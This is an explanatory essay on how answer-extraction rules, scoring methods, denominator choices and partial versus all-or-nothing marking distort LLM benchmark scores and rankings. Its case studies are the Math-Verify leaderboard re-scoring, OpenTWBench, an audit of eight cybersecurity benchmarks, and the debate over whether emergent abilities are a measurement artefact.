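Most of these are plain errors, though a strict teacher who asked for an exact value might also reject 0.333333. Hugging Face's replacement, Math-Verify, accepts it.

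Hugging Face applied Math-Verify to all 3,751 models ever submitted to that version of the leaderboard. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems and gained 4.66 points. Gains varied widely between model families. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put the answer in a LaTeX box, which the old scorer couldn't read. On the two algebra topics, a few models gained nearly 90 points. The top 20 for MATH-Hard changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. The top four in the overall ranking didn't change, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

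Staff had started investigating because Qwen's scores were far below those its developers reported. Anyone who trusted the independent leaderboard over the developers would have had the less accurate number.

A better parser can't help if the harness never finds the answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:", searched for that phrase with a regular expression, and used Math-Verify to compare the maths answers. This method still couldn't read an answer from more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's maths replies. It put the model's accuracy 30.4 points lower than the verdicts of another language model did, and those verdicts agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. Failure to find the answer accounted for 29.0 of the 30.4 points.

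### OpenTWBench: one leaderboard with two scorers

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese. The larger part comes from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations, and the leaderboard uses a sample of 22,021 of those questions. The smaller part, Formosa, has 1,696 questions about everyday life in Taiwan.

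In the paper's most striking comparison, one model scored 20.8% on a civics subject with an answer-extraction method called "pattern" and 93.9% with one called "box". Pattern searches the reply for an option letter, and once returned "W", which wasn't an option. Box accepts only a letter inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}` and marks everything else wrong.

Huang and colleagues present the 73-point gap as an effect of answer extraction, but the two runs also used different prompts. The pattern run sent only the question, while the box run added a system prompt instructing the model to finish with a boxed letter. The model therefore wrote different replies, and some of the gap must come from that instruction. A method's name doesn't show which prompt was used, because Twinkle Eval, the harness the suite runs on, has a separate setting for the system prompt.

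Better evidence comes from a mistake that Huang and colleagues found on their own leaderboard. The stated method was to read the boxed letter, but until 14 October 2026, if a reply had no boxed letter, the scorer took a letter from the start of the reply or, failing that, any option letter in the text. Models that boxed their answers less often got more of their score from this fallback. One model that used the box on 6% of exam questions ranked two places above a model that used it on 95%.

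The leaderboard had 215 scores at that point, 107 for the exams and 108 for Formosa. Removing the fallback changed 185 of them, 122 by more than one point and 49 by more than ten. The median score fell by 2.4 points. The replies were the same before and after, so the change in scoring caused all of these differences.

Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, was among the worst affected. It scores 16.5% on the exams when only boxed answers count and 47.9% when answers are extracted by pattern matching. The first score puts it last among the models in the paper's results table, and the second would put it level with the small models just above it, which score about 45% to 47%.

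The paper is inconsistent about what 16.5% is a percentage of. In the results table's caption, accuracy covers only replies with a boxed answer, but in the method description, an unreadable reply counts as wrong. The numbers fit the second definition. TAIDE boxed 32.2% of its answers. If 16.5% were its accuracy on those alone, it would have done much worse than the 25% expected from guessing. If 16.5% is its accuracy on all questions, then 51% of its boxed answers were right (16.5/32.2), which is close to the pattern-matching figure. The Formosa results also fit the second definition.

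| Test | Replies with a boxed answer (%) | Correct and boxed, of all questions (%) | Correct, of boxed answers only (%) | Correct by pattern matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 32.2 | 16.5 | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Formosa | 67.0 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 55.4 |

The fourth column is the second number in each row divided by the first. It could make TAIDE look better than it is if the model tended to box its answers on easier questions.

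The choice of scorer also affects the suite's findings about Taiwan. Huang and colleagues asked whether models tuned for Taiwan do relatively better on everyday knowledge than on professional exams. Seven such models ranked on average 6.9 places higher on Formosa than on the exams when only boxed answers counted, and 15.6 places higher with pattern matching. Three of the seven hardly ever used the box, so their boxed scores were near zero on both tests and could not show whether they did relatively better on one.

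### Why some scoring errors change a ranking

Suppose model $m$ gives the right answer to a share $T_m$ of the questions, and the scorer wrongly rejects a share $e_m$ of all its answers. The published score is $S_m = T_m - e_m$, and the gap between two models is

$$S_1 - S_2 = (T_1 - T_2) - (e_1 - e_2)$$

If scoring errors lower both models' scores by five points, the ranking is still right. If they lower the better model's score by more than the worse model's, the gap shrinks, and the worse model ranks higher once the difference in errors exceeds the true gap.

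An early version of OpenTWBench's system prompt produced a large difference of this kind. Its example of the answer format had 甲 inside the box, the first of a set of characters that number items in Chinese, much like A, B, C and D. The prompt said to put the option's letter there, but Mistral-Large-675B copied the example and answered with 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 throughout. On one subject, 827 of its 828 "unreadable" replies were real answers written in these characters. It scored 58.2% and came last among the models tested so far. With the same prompt, only 17 of Qwen3.8-27B's 60,389 replies were unreadable.

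Huang and colleagues first translated the characters into letters, which gave an estimated score of 83.4%. They then rewrote the prompt without an example letter and reran the model, which scored 83.9% and came first. The translation alone recovered 25.2 of the 25.7 points, so nearly all the lost points came from correct answers that the scorer could not read.

Ordinary formatting habits can have a similar effect. On multiple-choice questions, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that regular-expression scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 4B's accuracy barely changed, but it rose six places as other models fell. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, gives a smaller example from MMLU. Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B with a regular expression, but lower when people marked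 the answers.

The error can depend on the language rather than the model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a multilingual maths test whose scorer treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but this scorer would turn it into 1. A model could then appear worse at maths in German than in English only because it followed German punctuation.

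Better extraction doesn't always change the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which compares models in Korean and English, re-scored the Korean answers with an improved procedure to see whether extraction had caused the differences between the two languages. The rankings stayed almost the same, apart from one Gemma model. The effect of extraction on rankings depends on how differently the models format their answers, which is hard to know without looking at them.

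### Should a badly formatted answer count as wrong?

Strict scoring suits replies that another program will read, as with the tides question. There is also a case for it in ordinary tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts extraction failures as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the test's language. The models tested on MATH-Hard had also been shown the required sentence five times and still did not use it.

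A lenient scorer can also give credit for answers that the model never settled on. Qwen3.8-27B left 15.9% of questions on accounting and audit law without a readable answer. When Huang and colleagues doubled its token limit, the share fell only to 14.0%. In most of the replies that hit the limit, the model went back and forth between readings of the law without choosing an option. A fallback that accepts any option letter in the text would choose an answer for the model, and with four options it would be right about a quarter of the time by chance.

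The objection to strict scoring is that it combines two abilities in one number. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is a useful skill, but don't want it to affect a test of knowledge or reading. *EuroLLM-22B* makes the same argument and suggests leaving format to tests designed for it, such as IFEval, which checks whether models follow instructions. TAIDE's 16.5%, for example, is the product of a 32% rate of using the box and a 51% rate of being right, and a reader who sees only the 16.5% can't recover either rate.

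Leaving unreadable replies out of the total avoids this mixture but can hide a failure. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out. A hand check of 500 replies found that its parser had worked on 98.7% of them, and that the failures were mostly contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, or endless repetition. The paper calls these genuine faults of the models and concludes that it was right to exclude them, though a genuine fault seems like a reason to take marks off. The choice hardly matters when 1.3% of replies are unreadable, but for TAIDE, excluding them would raise the exam score from 16.5% to 51.2%.

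OpenTWBench now publishes the strict score, the lenient score and the share of replies with a readable answer. This is better than arguing over which score is right. Someone who needs answers as boxed letters can use the strict score, and someone interested in knowledge of Taiwan can use the lenient one. When the share of readable answers is low, the two scores may be far apart.

The readable share misses some errors. Unreadable replies explain only 0.5 of the 23.8 points that Qwen-3 32B lost on multiple-choice questions. For the rest, the harness found an answer but failed to match it with the reference. Exact match would reject a reply such as "B. The Moon's gravity" if the reference is "B", whereas a scorer that checks only the beginning would accept it. This choice of scorer also matters for the cybersecurity test RedSage-Bench. The readable share also depends on the extraction rule,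 and a share close to 100% may just mean that the rule accepts almost anything. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of models that debate each other, the parser normally falls back on the last valid letter in a reply. Without this fallback, it could identify the majority answer both before and after the debate in only 957 of 1,620 records, and it classified 55 of those differently.

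### Letting a model read the answers

A model judge could replace extraction rules. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small one, with 210 million parameters, that matched their reference labels on 93.7% of answers to the MATH benchmark, compared with 73.3% for the regular expression. But JudgeLM-33B, a far larger model built specifically for grading, matched only 45.5%. Switching to a judge can therefore make scoring less accurate, and readers can't tell from the label "model judge" which of these results to expect.

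Using several judges doesn't guarantee a careful check either. Huang and colleagues had three models vet draft questions for Formosa and kept only those that all three approved. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the third 36%, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the third judge's verdicts. They then dropped the panel and tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate faults, such as a wrong answer key. Every competent candidate caught all the faults, and the judges disagreed only on matters of taste, such as whether a question was interesting.

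## Cybersecurity benchmarks scored again in 2026

Each case so far involved one leaderboard or benchmark, but in September 2026 Berriche, Shalby and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Their paper, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), covers 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, and they ran ten models on all of them. Most of the questions are multiple choice. Others ask a model to rate the severity of a software vulnerability, classify the weakness behind it, or name the hacking group responsible for an attack.

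The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four open models tuned for cybersecurity. Buyers often choose tuned models by their benchmark rankings, so a scoring error can affect which one a security team installs.

The team ran each benchmark in its original setup, as far as they could reconstruct it, and again in a common harness that kept the questions and reference answers but standardised the rest.

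### A score as a chain of five stages

Berriche and colleagues write the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

From the inside out, $D$ is the dataset, $P$ turns it into prompts, $I$ runs the model on them, $E$ extracts and marks the answers, and $A$ combines the marks. The formula shows which steps must be repeated after a change. A change to $E$ or $A$ requires only re-scoring the existing outputs, while a change to $P$ or $I$ requires generating new ones.

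Four of the stages have settings, nine in all.

| Stage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt template, chat formatting |
| Inference | Decoding, maximum output length, stop sequences |
| Extraction and scoring | Extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator rule |
| Aggregation | Aggregation rule |

The team could not recover 44 of the 72 settings (nine for each of eight benchmarks) from the documentation. The documentation gives no value for 36 of them. For the other eight, it conflicts with the released files, or the files conflict with each other. CyberMetric's paper specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but its script sets no temperature. AthenaBench converts errors into a percentage using a constant, 7.7, that appears only in a configuration file. CTI-Bench's documentation describes exact matching of attackers' names, but its code also gives credit for related groups.

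The denominator rule is the most neglected of the scoring settings. Only one benchmark, the computer security part of MMLU (MMLU-CS), documents it.

The count of 44 covers gaps in documentation, and an evaluator can find some of the missing values by reading the code. Still, the count seems at odds with *MEQA* (2025), which rated nine cybersecurity question sets against a list of criteria and concluded that many do well on reproducibility. The audit includes three of those sets and found five or six gaps in each.

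### Faults that arise before scoring

The team found 15 recurring faults. In several of the largest, the model never got to give an answer, so the scorer did not cause them.

SecEval limits replies to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The evaluation code saved the messages as if they were replies, found stray letters from A to D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

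RedSage-Bench stops a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes some reasoning and a line break before it answers, so it scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% once the team let it finish and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer.

CyberMetric prompts the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 copied the X literally, and the tuned model Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions. The score of Primus-Merged, also a tuned model, rose from 17.2% to 57.2% when the team replaced the script's default decoding with the sampling described in the paper.

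Re-scoring can't correct any of these results. Most readers would be suspicious of a 0.3% score for GPT-5.4, but they might accept 17.2% for a small open model as a real measurement.

Some answer keys are also wrong. One RedSage-Bench question is about the length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the key gives 60 instead of 52. Using an automated check, the team found 238 wrong keys among 998 questions. They checked only questions on which at least half the models had given the same answer, different from the key's, so this isn't the benchmarks' overall error rate.

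### Five scores on RedSage-Bench

RedSage-Bench's code applies three scorers to the same stored replies: exact match, prefix match (which checks only how the reply starts) and a regular expression that searches for a letter. Its developers don't designate one as the main score. The table also gives results from two separate runs, one with log-probability scoring and one in the common harness. All figures are averages over five subjects.

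| Model | Exact (%) | Prefix (%) | Pattern (%) | Log-probability (%) | Common harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | – | 90.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 | – | 91.1 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 84.7 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.2 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 85.7 |
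| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 75.1 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 84.8 |

Primus-Merged scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match because it often gives the right letter and then adds more text. The replies are the same in both cases, so the entire 79.7-point difference comes from the scoring method. RedSage-Qwen3, which the benchmark's developers built, scores 75.2 points lower under exact match for the same reason.

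Exact and prefix match scores differ by less than two points for six models and by between 24 and 80 points for the other four, so the median difference of 1.3 points doesn't show how much the choice can matter. When the third scorer is included, the median difference between a model's best and worst results is about 13 points.

*RedSage* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes log-probability scoring for multiple choice, but prefix or pattern matching for instruction-tuned models. Its published subject scores for three instruction-tuned models, RedSage-Qwen3, Primus-Merged and Foundation-Sec, average 84.1%, 73.9% and 75.2%. These averages are within a point of the audit's log-probability scores, whereas prefix matching gives 86.0%, 80.0% and 79.1%. The published figures therefore look like log-probability scores, although differences between the two sets of runs could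 have produced this match by chance.

The averaging rule differs too. *RedSage* reports 84.83% for RedSage-Qwen3, not 84.1%, because it first groups the five subjects into three categories.

### Probabilities against written answers

Gemma-4 scores 45.7% when its written answers are scored by pattern matching and 86.6% under log-probability scoring. Qwen3.6 scores 85.9% and 59.2%, respectively. The scores come from paired runs on the same questions, so the gaps also include differences in how each run presented the questions.

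On MMLU-CS, Qwen3.6 scores 23 points higher by log-probability (80%) than on written answers (57%), but on RedSage-Bench it scores 26.7 points lower by log-probability. These results don't support the conclusion that Gemma-4 suits one method and Qwen3.6 the other. Chat formatting may be the reason for the reversal, as it probably was when Verma got 21.1% from a model that could score 77.2%, but Berriche and colleagues didn't isolate its effect.

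Gemma-4 scores 86.9% on the common harness, which also uses written answers. Its 45.7% score came from one particular way of asking for and reading written answers, so it is weak evidence about generative scoring in general.

The two methods can also agree on a misleading score. GPT-OSS scores 84.7% in the common harness, but 25.5% with one method and 26.7% with the other, both close to what guessing would give on four options. A careful evaluator who saw only the two low scores might take their agreement as confirmation that the model knows very little about security.

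For the eight open models, the median gap between the two methods is 2.8 points on RedSage-Bench, the figure the audit reports. The median gap is 5.5 points on MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions, so each is worth one point.

### Naming the attacker

In CTI-Bench, the model reads a report of an attack with the group's name removed and must name the group. The benchmark's code scores the 50 answers under a strict rule, which accepts only the right group, and a lenient rule, which also accepts groups with a known connection to it. In one case the right answer was SideCopy and Llama-3.3 named Transparent Tribe, a related group, which only the lenient rule accepted. Llama-3.3 got 22 answers right (44%) under the strict rule and 35 (70%) under the lenient one.

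The common harness is in between. It counts two names for the same group, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear, as a match, but gives no credit for a related group.

Berriche and colleagues report that attribution scores differ by up to 70 points depending on the marking, but the largest difference compares answers to different questions. Llama-3.3 scored 70% on CTI-Bench and 0% on AthenaBench, which has its own 100 questions and marks each answer right or wrong. Credit for related groups accounts for only 26 of those 70 points, because Llama-3.3 scored 44% on CTI-Bench under strict marking.

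Replacing the strict scorer with the lenient one changes a model's score on identical answers by a median of 14 points, and by at most 30, for Qwen3.6. Only one of the 45 pairs of models, Gemma-4 and Primus-Nemotron, swaps places in the ranking, because most models score higher with the lenient scorer.

### Two readable answers in a thousand

In another CTI-Bench task, the model reads a description of a vulnerability and must give the code for the underlying weakness in a public catalogue. Gemma-4 mostly failed to produce a code, typically repeating the number 262594 over and over. The extraction rule found a code in only two of its 1,000 replies, and both were correct.

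Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $v$ the number of readable ones and $n$ the number of questions. CTI-Bench's code drops unreadable replies and reports $c/v$, which is 2/2, or 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives $c/n$, which is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The two are related by the readable share:

$$\frac{c}{n} = \frac{c}{v} \times \frac{v}{n}$$

With a readable share of 0.2%, the first score is 500 times the second.

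Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on this task in the common harness. Getting this score required new replies, because changing the denominator can't recover answers the model didn't write. Gemma-4 ranks first of the ten models under CTI-Bench's own rule, last if unreadable replies count as wrong, and fifth in the common harness.

The usual lesson from such a case is to count unreadable answers as wrong, which prevents a score of 100.0% based on two answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how to route questions among several models, does this and calls it the conservative choice, because dropping unreadable answers would silently shrink the denominator.

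The audit's appendix, however, lists 19 combinations of model and task where dropping unreadable replies instead of counting them as wrong changed the score by more than five points. In all 19, the score with those replies dropped was closer to the model's later score in the common harness. It was off by a median of 3.3 points, compared with 49.6 for the score with them counted as wrong. On one multiple-choice task, Primus-Nemotron scored 91.1% with unreadable replies dropped, 8.6% with them counted as wrong, and 91.0% in the common harness.

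The comparison somewhat favours dropping unparsed replies, because the common harness was built to forgive bad formatting. A score based on a handful of replies is also mostly luck. One different answer would have cut Gemma-4's score from 100% to 50%. Still, the conservative rule would often have badly misled anyone trying to learn what a model knows about security. Publishing $c$, $v$ and $n$ lets readers calculate either score.

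AthenaBench's severity task shows the same effect, although its score isn't a count of correct answers. Its code excludes any reply with no readable severity rating, and Gemma-4 scored 85.4% under this rule. When the team included those replies and assigned them the largest possible error, the score fell to 0.0%. The median drop across the affected models was 55.9 points.

How unreadable answers are scored matters much less when there are few of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drops them, but only 71 of its 102,048 answers were unreadable, so including them could change the pooled accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points.

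### Effects on rankings

Although CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test severity rating and attacker attribution, their rankings of the ten models were only weakly correlated on either task. Kendall's tau-b is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, about 0 when they do so for half the pairs, and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. It was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution, which means that roughly 29 and 28 of the 45 pairs were in the same order on both benchmarks.

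The first figure is hard to reproduce. The original scores in the audit's appendix give about 0.58 for severity (agreement on 35 pairs) and about 0.20 for attribution.

Berriche and colleagues put much of the disagreement over severity down to the direction of the scale. CTI-Bench reports the average error, so lower is better, and AthenaBench converts it to a percentage:

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{7.7}\right)$$

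Converting errors to percentages can't explain the change in the models' ranking between the two severity tasks unless someone reads one of the scales in reverse, because a smaller error never gives a lower percentage. Reading a scale in reverse would move the top model nine places, but the audit reports no move of more than five. The tasks also have different questions, extraction rules and denominator rules, any of which could explain the change.

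In the best-known result, every model of the ten except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark when run in the common harness. On MMLU-CS, the security-tuned Primus-Nemotron led GPT-5.4 by 87% to 74% in the original setup but trailed it by 76% to 87% in the common harness. All four tuned models fell three to seven places on that benchmark. Gemma-4 rose on all eight benchmarks.

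The common harness changed the prompts, decoding and output limits as well as the scorer, so this result required new replies and can't be attributed to scoring alone. To separate the causes, the team scored both the old and the new replies with one regular expression, then compared its scores on the new replies with those of the harness's model judge. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, where 1 means an identical order.

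| Benchmark | Same scorer, new replies | Same replies, new scorer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |

New replies changed the order of the models more than changing the scorer did on five of the eight benchmarks. Changing the scorer barely changed the ranking on AthenaBench but reordered the models heavily on MMLU-CS and SecEval. The new MMLU-CS scores all lie between 74% and 90% on 100 questions, however, so small differences can change a model's rank.

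Another study from the same month and field, *Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026), changed only the scorer. It examined programs that turn threat reports into short statements such as "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike". The scorer has to decide whether such a statement matches a reference such as "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon". Hakim and Song applied eight matching rules to the stored output of ten programs on 50 documents, and 11 of the 45 pairs of programs changed order. One program scored zero under exact match and 0.414, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the rule ignored the verb.

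Hakim and Song also re-scored one set of statements from their own program under different matching rules and got F1 scores from 0.16 to 0.70. A rival program scored higher than theirs under every rule they tried, so even a very large change in scores can leave a ranking unchanged. They could reconstruct the matching rule from the publication for only five of 12 published systems and benchmarks in this area.

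### The common harness as a yardstick

The common harness marks replies with a model judge, GPT-5.4, which is also one of the models under test. The team had Sonnet 4.6 mark the stored replies of the other nine models again on 22 of the 23 tasks, and the two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it marked its own replies. People checked 80 randomly chosen verdicts and agreed with all of them. On 120 verdicts chosen to be difficult, GPT-5.4 was right 94.2% of the time.

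Those are good results for a judge that mostly has to find a letter, but they don't show how well it would make harder judgments. In matching statements from threat reports, Hakim and Song cite a judge that agreed with human reviewers 86.0% of the time, though none of the mechanical rules they tested got above 71%. GPT-5.4 is also a hosted service, so if OpenAI changes or withdraws it, nobody will be able to run the same scorer on a new model.

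The "original" setups are a bigger weakness. SecBench's developers released neither a prompt nor a scorer, so the team wrote both and limited replies to 16 tokens. The average score rose from 59.8% in this setup to 81.9% in the common harness, but the team designed both setups. The official method for MMLU-CS is log-probability scoring, which the two closed models don't support. The "original" ranking uses written answers instead.

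SECURE's developers released no rule for extracting answers from replies, so the team supplied one that took the first option letter. Primus-Merged often began its replies by repeating the list of options, so the rule often picked A. The audit classifies the resulting 48-point gap between Primus-Merged and its peers as a prompt fault, though the extraction rule seems to have contributed at least as much.

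The changes in rank on these benchmarks show how much two competent evaluators' results could differ if they filled the same gaps differently. This is a problem for anyone comparing scores, but it doesn't show that the developers' published rankings were wrong. *Auditing the Audit* warns that failures such as unfaithful scoring and faulty regular expressions can silently reverse an audit's conclusions, and demonstrates these failures on its own audit of five safety benchmarks.

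All of the audit's figures come from cybersecurity. Berriche and colleagues expect mechanical faults such as token limits and denominators to turn up in other fields, but didn't test this. The expectation is reasonable because the maths and Taiwanese leaderboards had extraction faults of the same kind, though the effects may differ in size. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, which reproduced four general, science and engineering benchmarks, found that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Its largest effect was unrelated to scoring and came from removing the model's tools, which cut o4-mini's score on a materials science test from 74% to 38%.

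### The record the team recommends

Berriche and colleagues want every benchmark release to include "evaluation pipeline cards", with one for each task, because tasks in the same benchmark can use different scorers.

| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Benchmark, task, split, metric, pipeline version |
| Dataset | Questions scored, exclusions, source of the answers, date of any outside reference |
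| Prompt | Exact prompts, solved examples, chat formatting, answer format |
| Inference | Decoding, output limit, stop sequences, random seed, limits set by the host |
| Extraction | Executable rule or judge, with the judge's prompt and settings |
| Scoring | Metric, credit rule, aliases, unreadable replies, denominator rule |
| Aggregation | How marks combine into the task's score |
| Reliability | Known weak points and the checks that detect them |
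| Reproducibility | What each run must save, and which changes need new replies |

Each run has a separate record that gives the model's identity, the date and the results, and refers to the card. The team wants each card to have one version for people and one for software. It has exported its own results to a shared format called Every Eval Ever.

The worked example, a card for CTI-Bench's severity task, omits some of the items on the list. Under extraction, the software version gives only "pinned semantic extractor" and doesn't specify the judge, version or prompt. Under scoring, it records that unreadable replies are "retained" but not what error each one receives. On AthenaBench's version of the task, the team assigned these replies the maximum error of 10. An evaluator who chose a smaller number could follow the card exactly and still report a better average from the same replies.

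## Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking

Even if a scorer reads every answer correctly, someone has to decide how much credit an incomplete answer gets. Giving credit for naming a related hacking group raised Llama-3.3's score on CTI-Bench's attribution questions by 26 points. The decision matters more on long tasks, where a model can do most of the work and still not finish. It was also central to a 2023 dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger.

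### Why smooth progress can look sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Arithmetic was a leading example. On problems with long answers, the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored about zero and the largest scored far higher. Such jumps worried safety researchers because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

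Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness came mainly from the marking. An arithmetic answer got full marks if every digit was right and zero otherwise. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. It gets the first two tokens right with probability $p \times p$, and all $L$ tokens of an answer with probability

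$$P(\text{all right}) = p^L$$

A partial-credit rule could count the wrong tokens instead. The expected number is $L(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises.

| Chance that each token is right (%) | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Whole 5-token answer right (%) | Whole 20-token answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.0001 |
| 60 | 8 | 7.8 | 0.004 |
| 70 | 6 | 16.8 | 0.08 |
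| 80 | 4 | 32.8 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 2 | 59.0 | 12.2 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 95.1 | 81.8 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds about one point to the score on 20-token answers, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds almost 70. Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although anyone who knew $p$ and $L$ could have predicted it.

Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions with 20-token answers, a model that gets 80% of tokens right has about a 31% chance of scoring zero under all-or-nothing marking. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, every GPT-3 model they tried did better than chance, even with this marking.

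Multiple choice has a different kind of threshold. If the right option's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.32 while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.31, the mark jumps from zero to one. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so it falls only from 0.49 to 0.46.

The paper's best evidence comes from scoring the same GPT-3 outputs in two ways. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, Schaeffer and colleagues found that performance jumped as models got larger when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted the token edits needed to correct it. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities previously labelled emergent had appeared under exact match or multiple-choice marking. That percentage would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used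 those two metrics anyway. But when they scored Google's LaMDA models on the same tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

### When nearly right is still wrong

Some tasks need the whole answer to be correct. If the correct sum is 4,812, then 1,812 and 4,813 each have one wrong digit, so a rule that counts wrong digits gives them the same score, although one is off by 3,000 and the other by 1. Neither is useful to someone paying an invoice. The smooth curves show that the smaller models were getting closer to correct answers, but a model can do that without being able to add.

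Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong at once. At the extreme, a model that gets 60% of its digits right could have 60% of its answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, while another with the same digit accuracy could get three digits right in every five-digit answer and never produce a correct answer. The formula explains how a jump can arise, but it can't reliably convert one kind of score into the other.

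Later researchers also found sudden changes that remained under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve when the training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell below a certain level.

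*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. Under exact match, their results fell into two separate groups. The results still clustered when the researchers switched to a continuous error, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincided across several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced.

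These results are about training stages and random starting points, while Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked fixed outputs from models of different sizes, so the papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Partial credit can therefore give early warning of a new ability, but not reliably.

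### Two systems and ten tasks

The marking rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system A earns 60% of the marks on each of ten tasks but completes none, while system B completes four tasks and earns nothing on the other six. A ranks higher with partial credit, averaging 60% to B's 40%, but lower with all-or-nothing marking, which gives A 0% and leaves B at 40%.

| Marking rule | System A (%) | System B (%) |
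|---|---|---|
| Average partial credit | 60 | 40 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 40 |
| Tasks with at least half marks | 100 | 40 |

A leads by 20 points under partial credit and trails by 40 on completed tasks. With a pass mark of 50%, A leads by 60. Either of the last two results could be reported as a "success rate", so the record also has to include the pass mark.

The average says little about how many tasks a system finished. If $s$ is the average partial credit and $c$ is the share of tasks completed, then

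$$0 \le c \le s$$

because every completed task contributes a full mark to the average. A system with an average of 60% might have completed six tasks in ten, or none. Publishing the mark for each task settles this, and it lets readers apply a different pass mark.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale on real leaderboards. SlopCodeBench has coding agents extend their own programs through 196 checkpoints. The data company Snorkel AI publishes a leaderboard for it with three solve rates, and each of the top three systems leads on a different one.

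| System | Strict (%) | All tests at the checkpoint (%) | Core tests only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | **16.33** | 31.63 | 69.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 14.29 | **32.14** | 70.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.29 | 29.59 | **73.98** |

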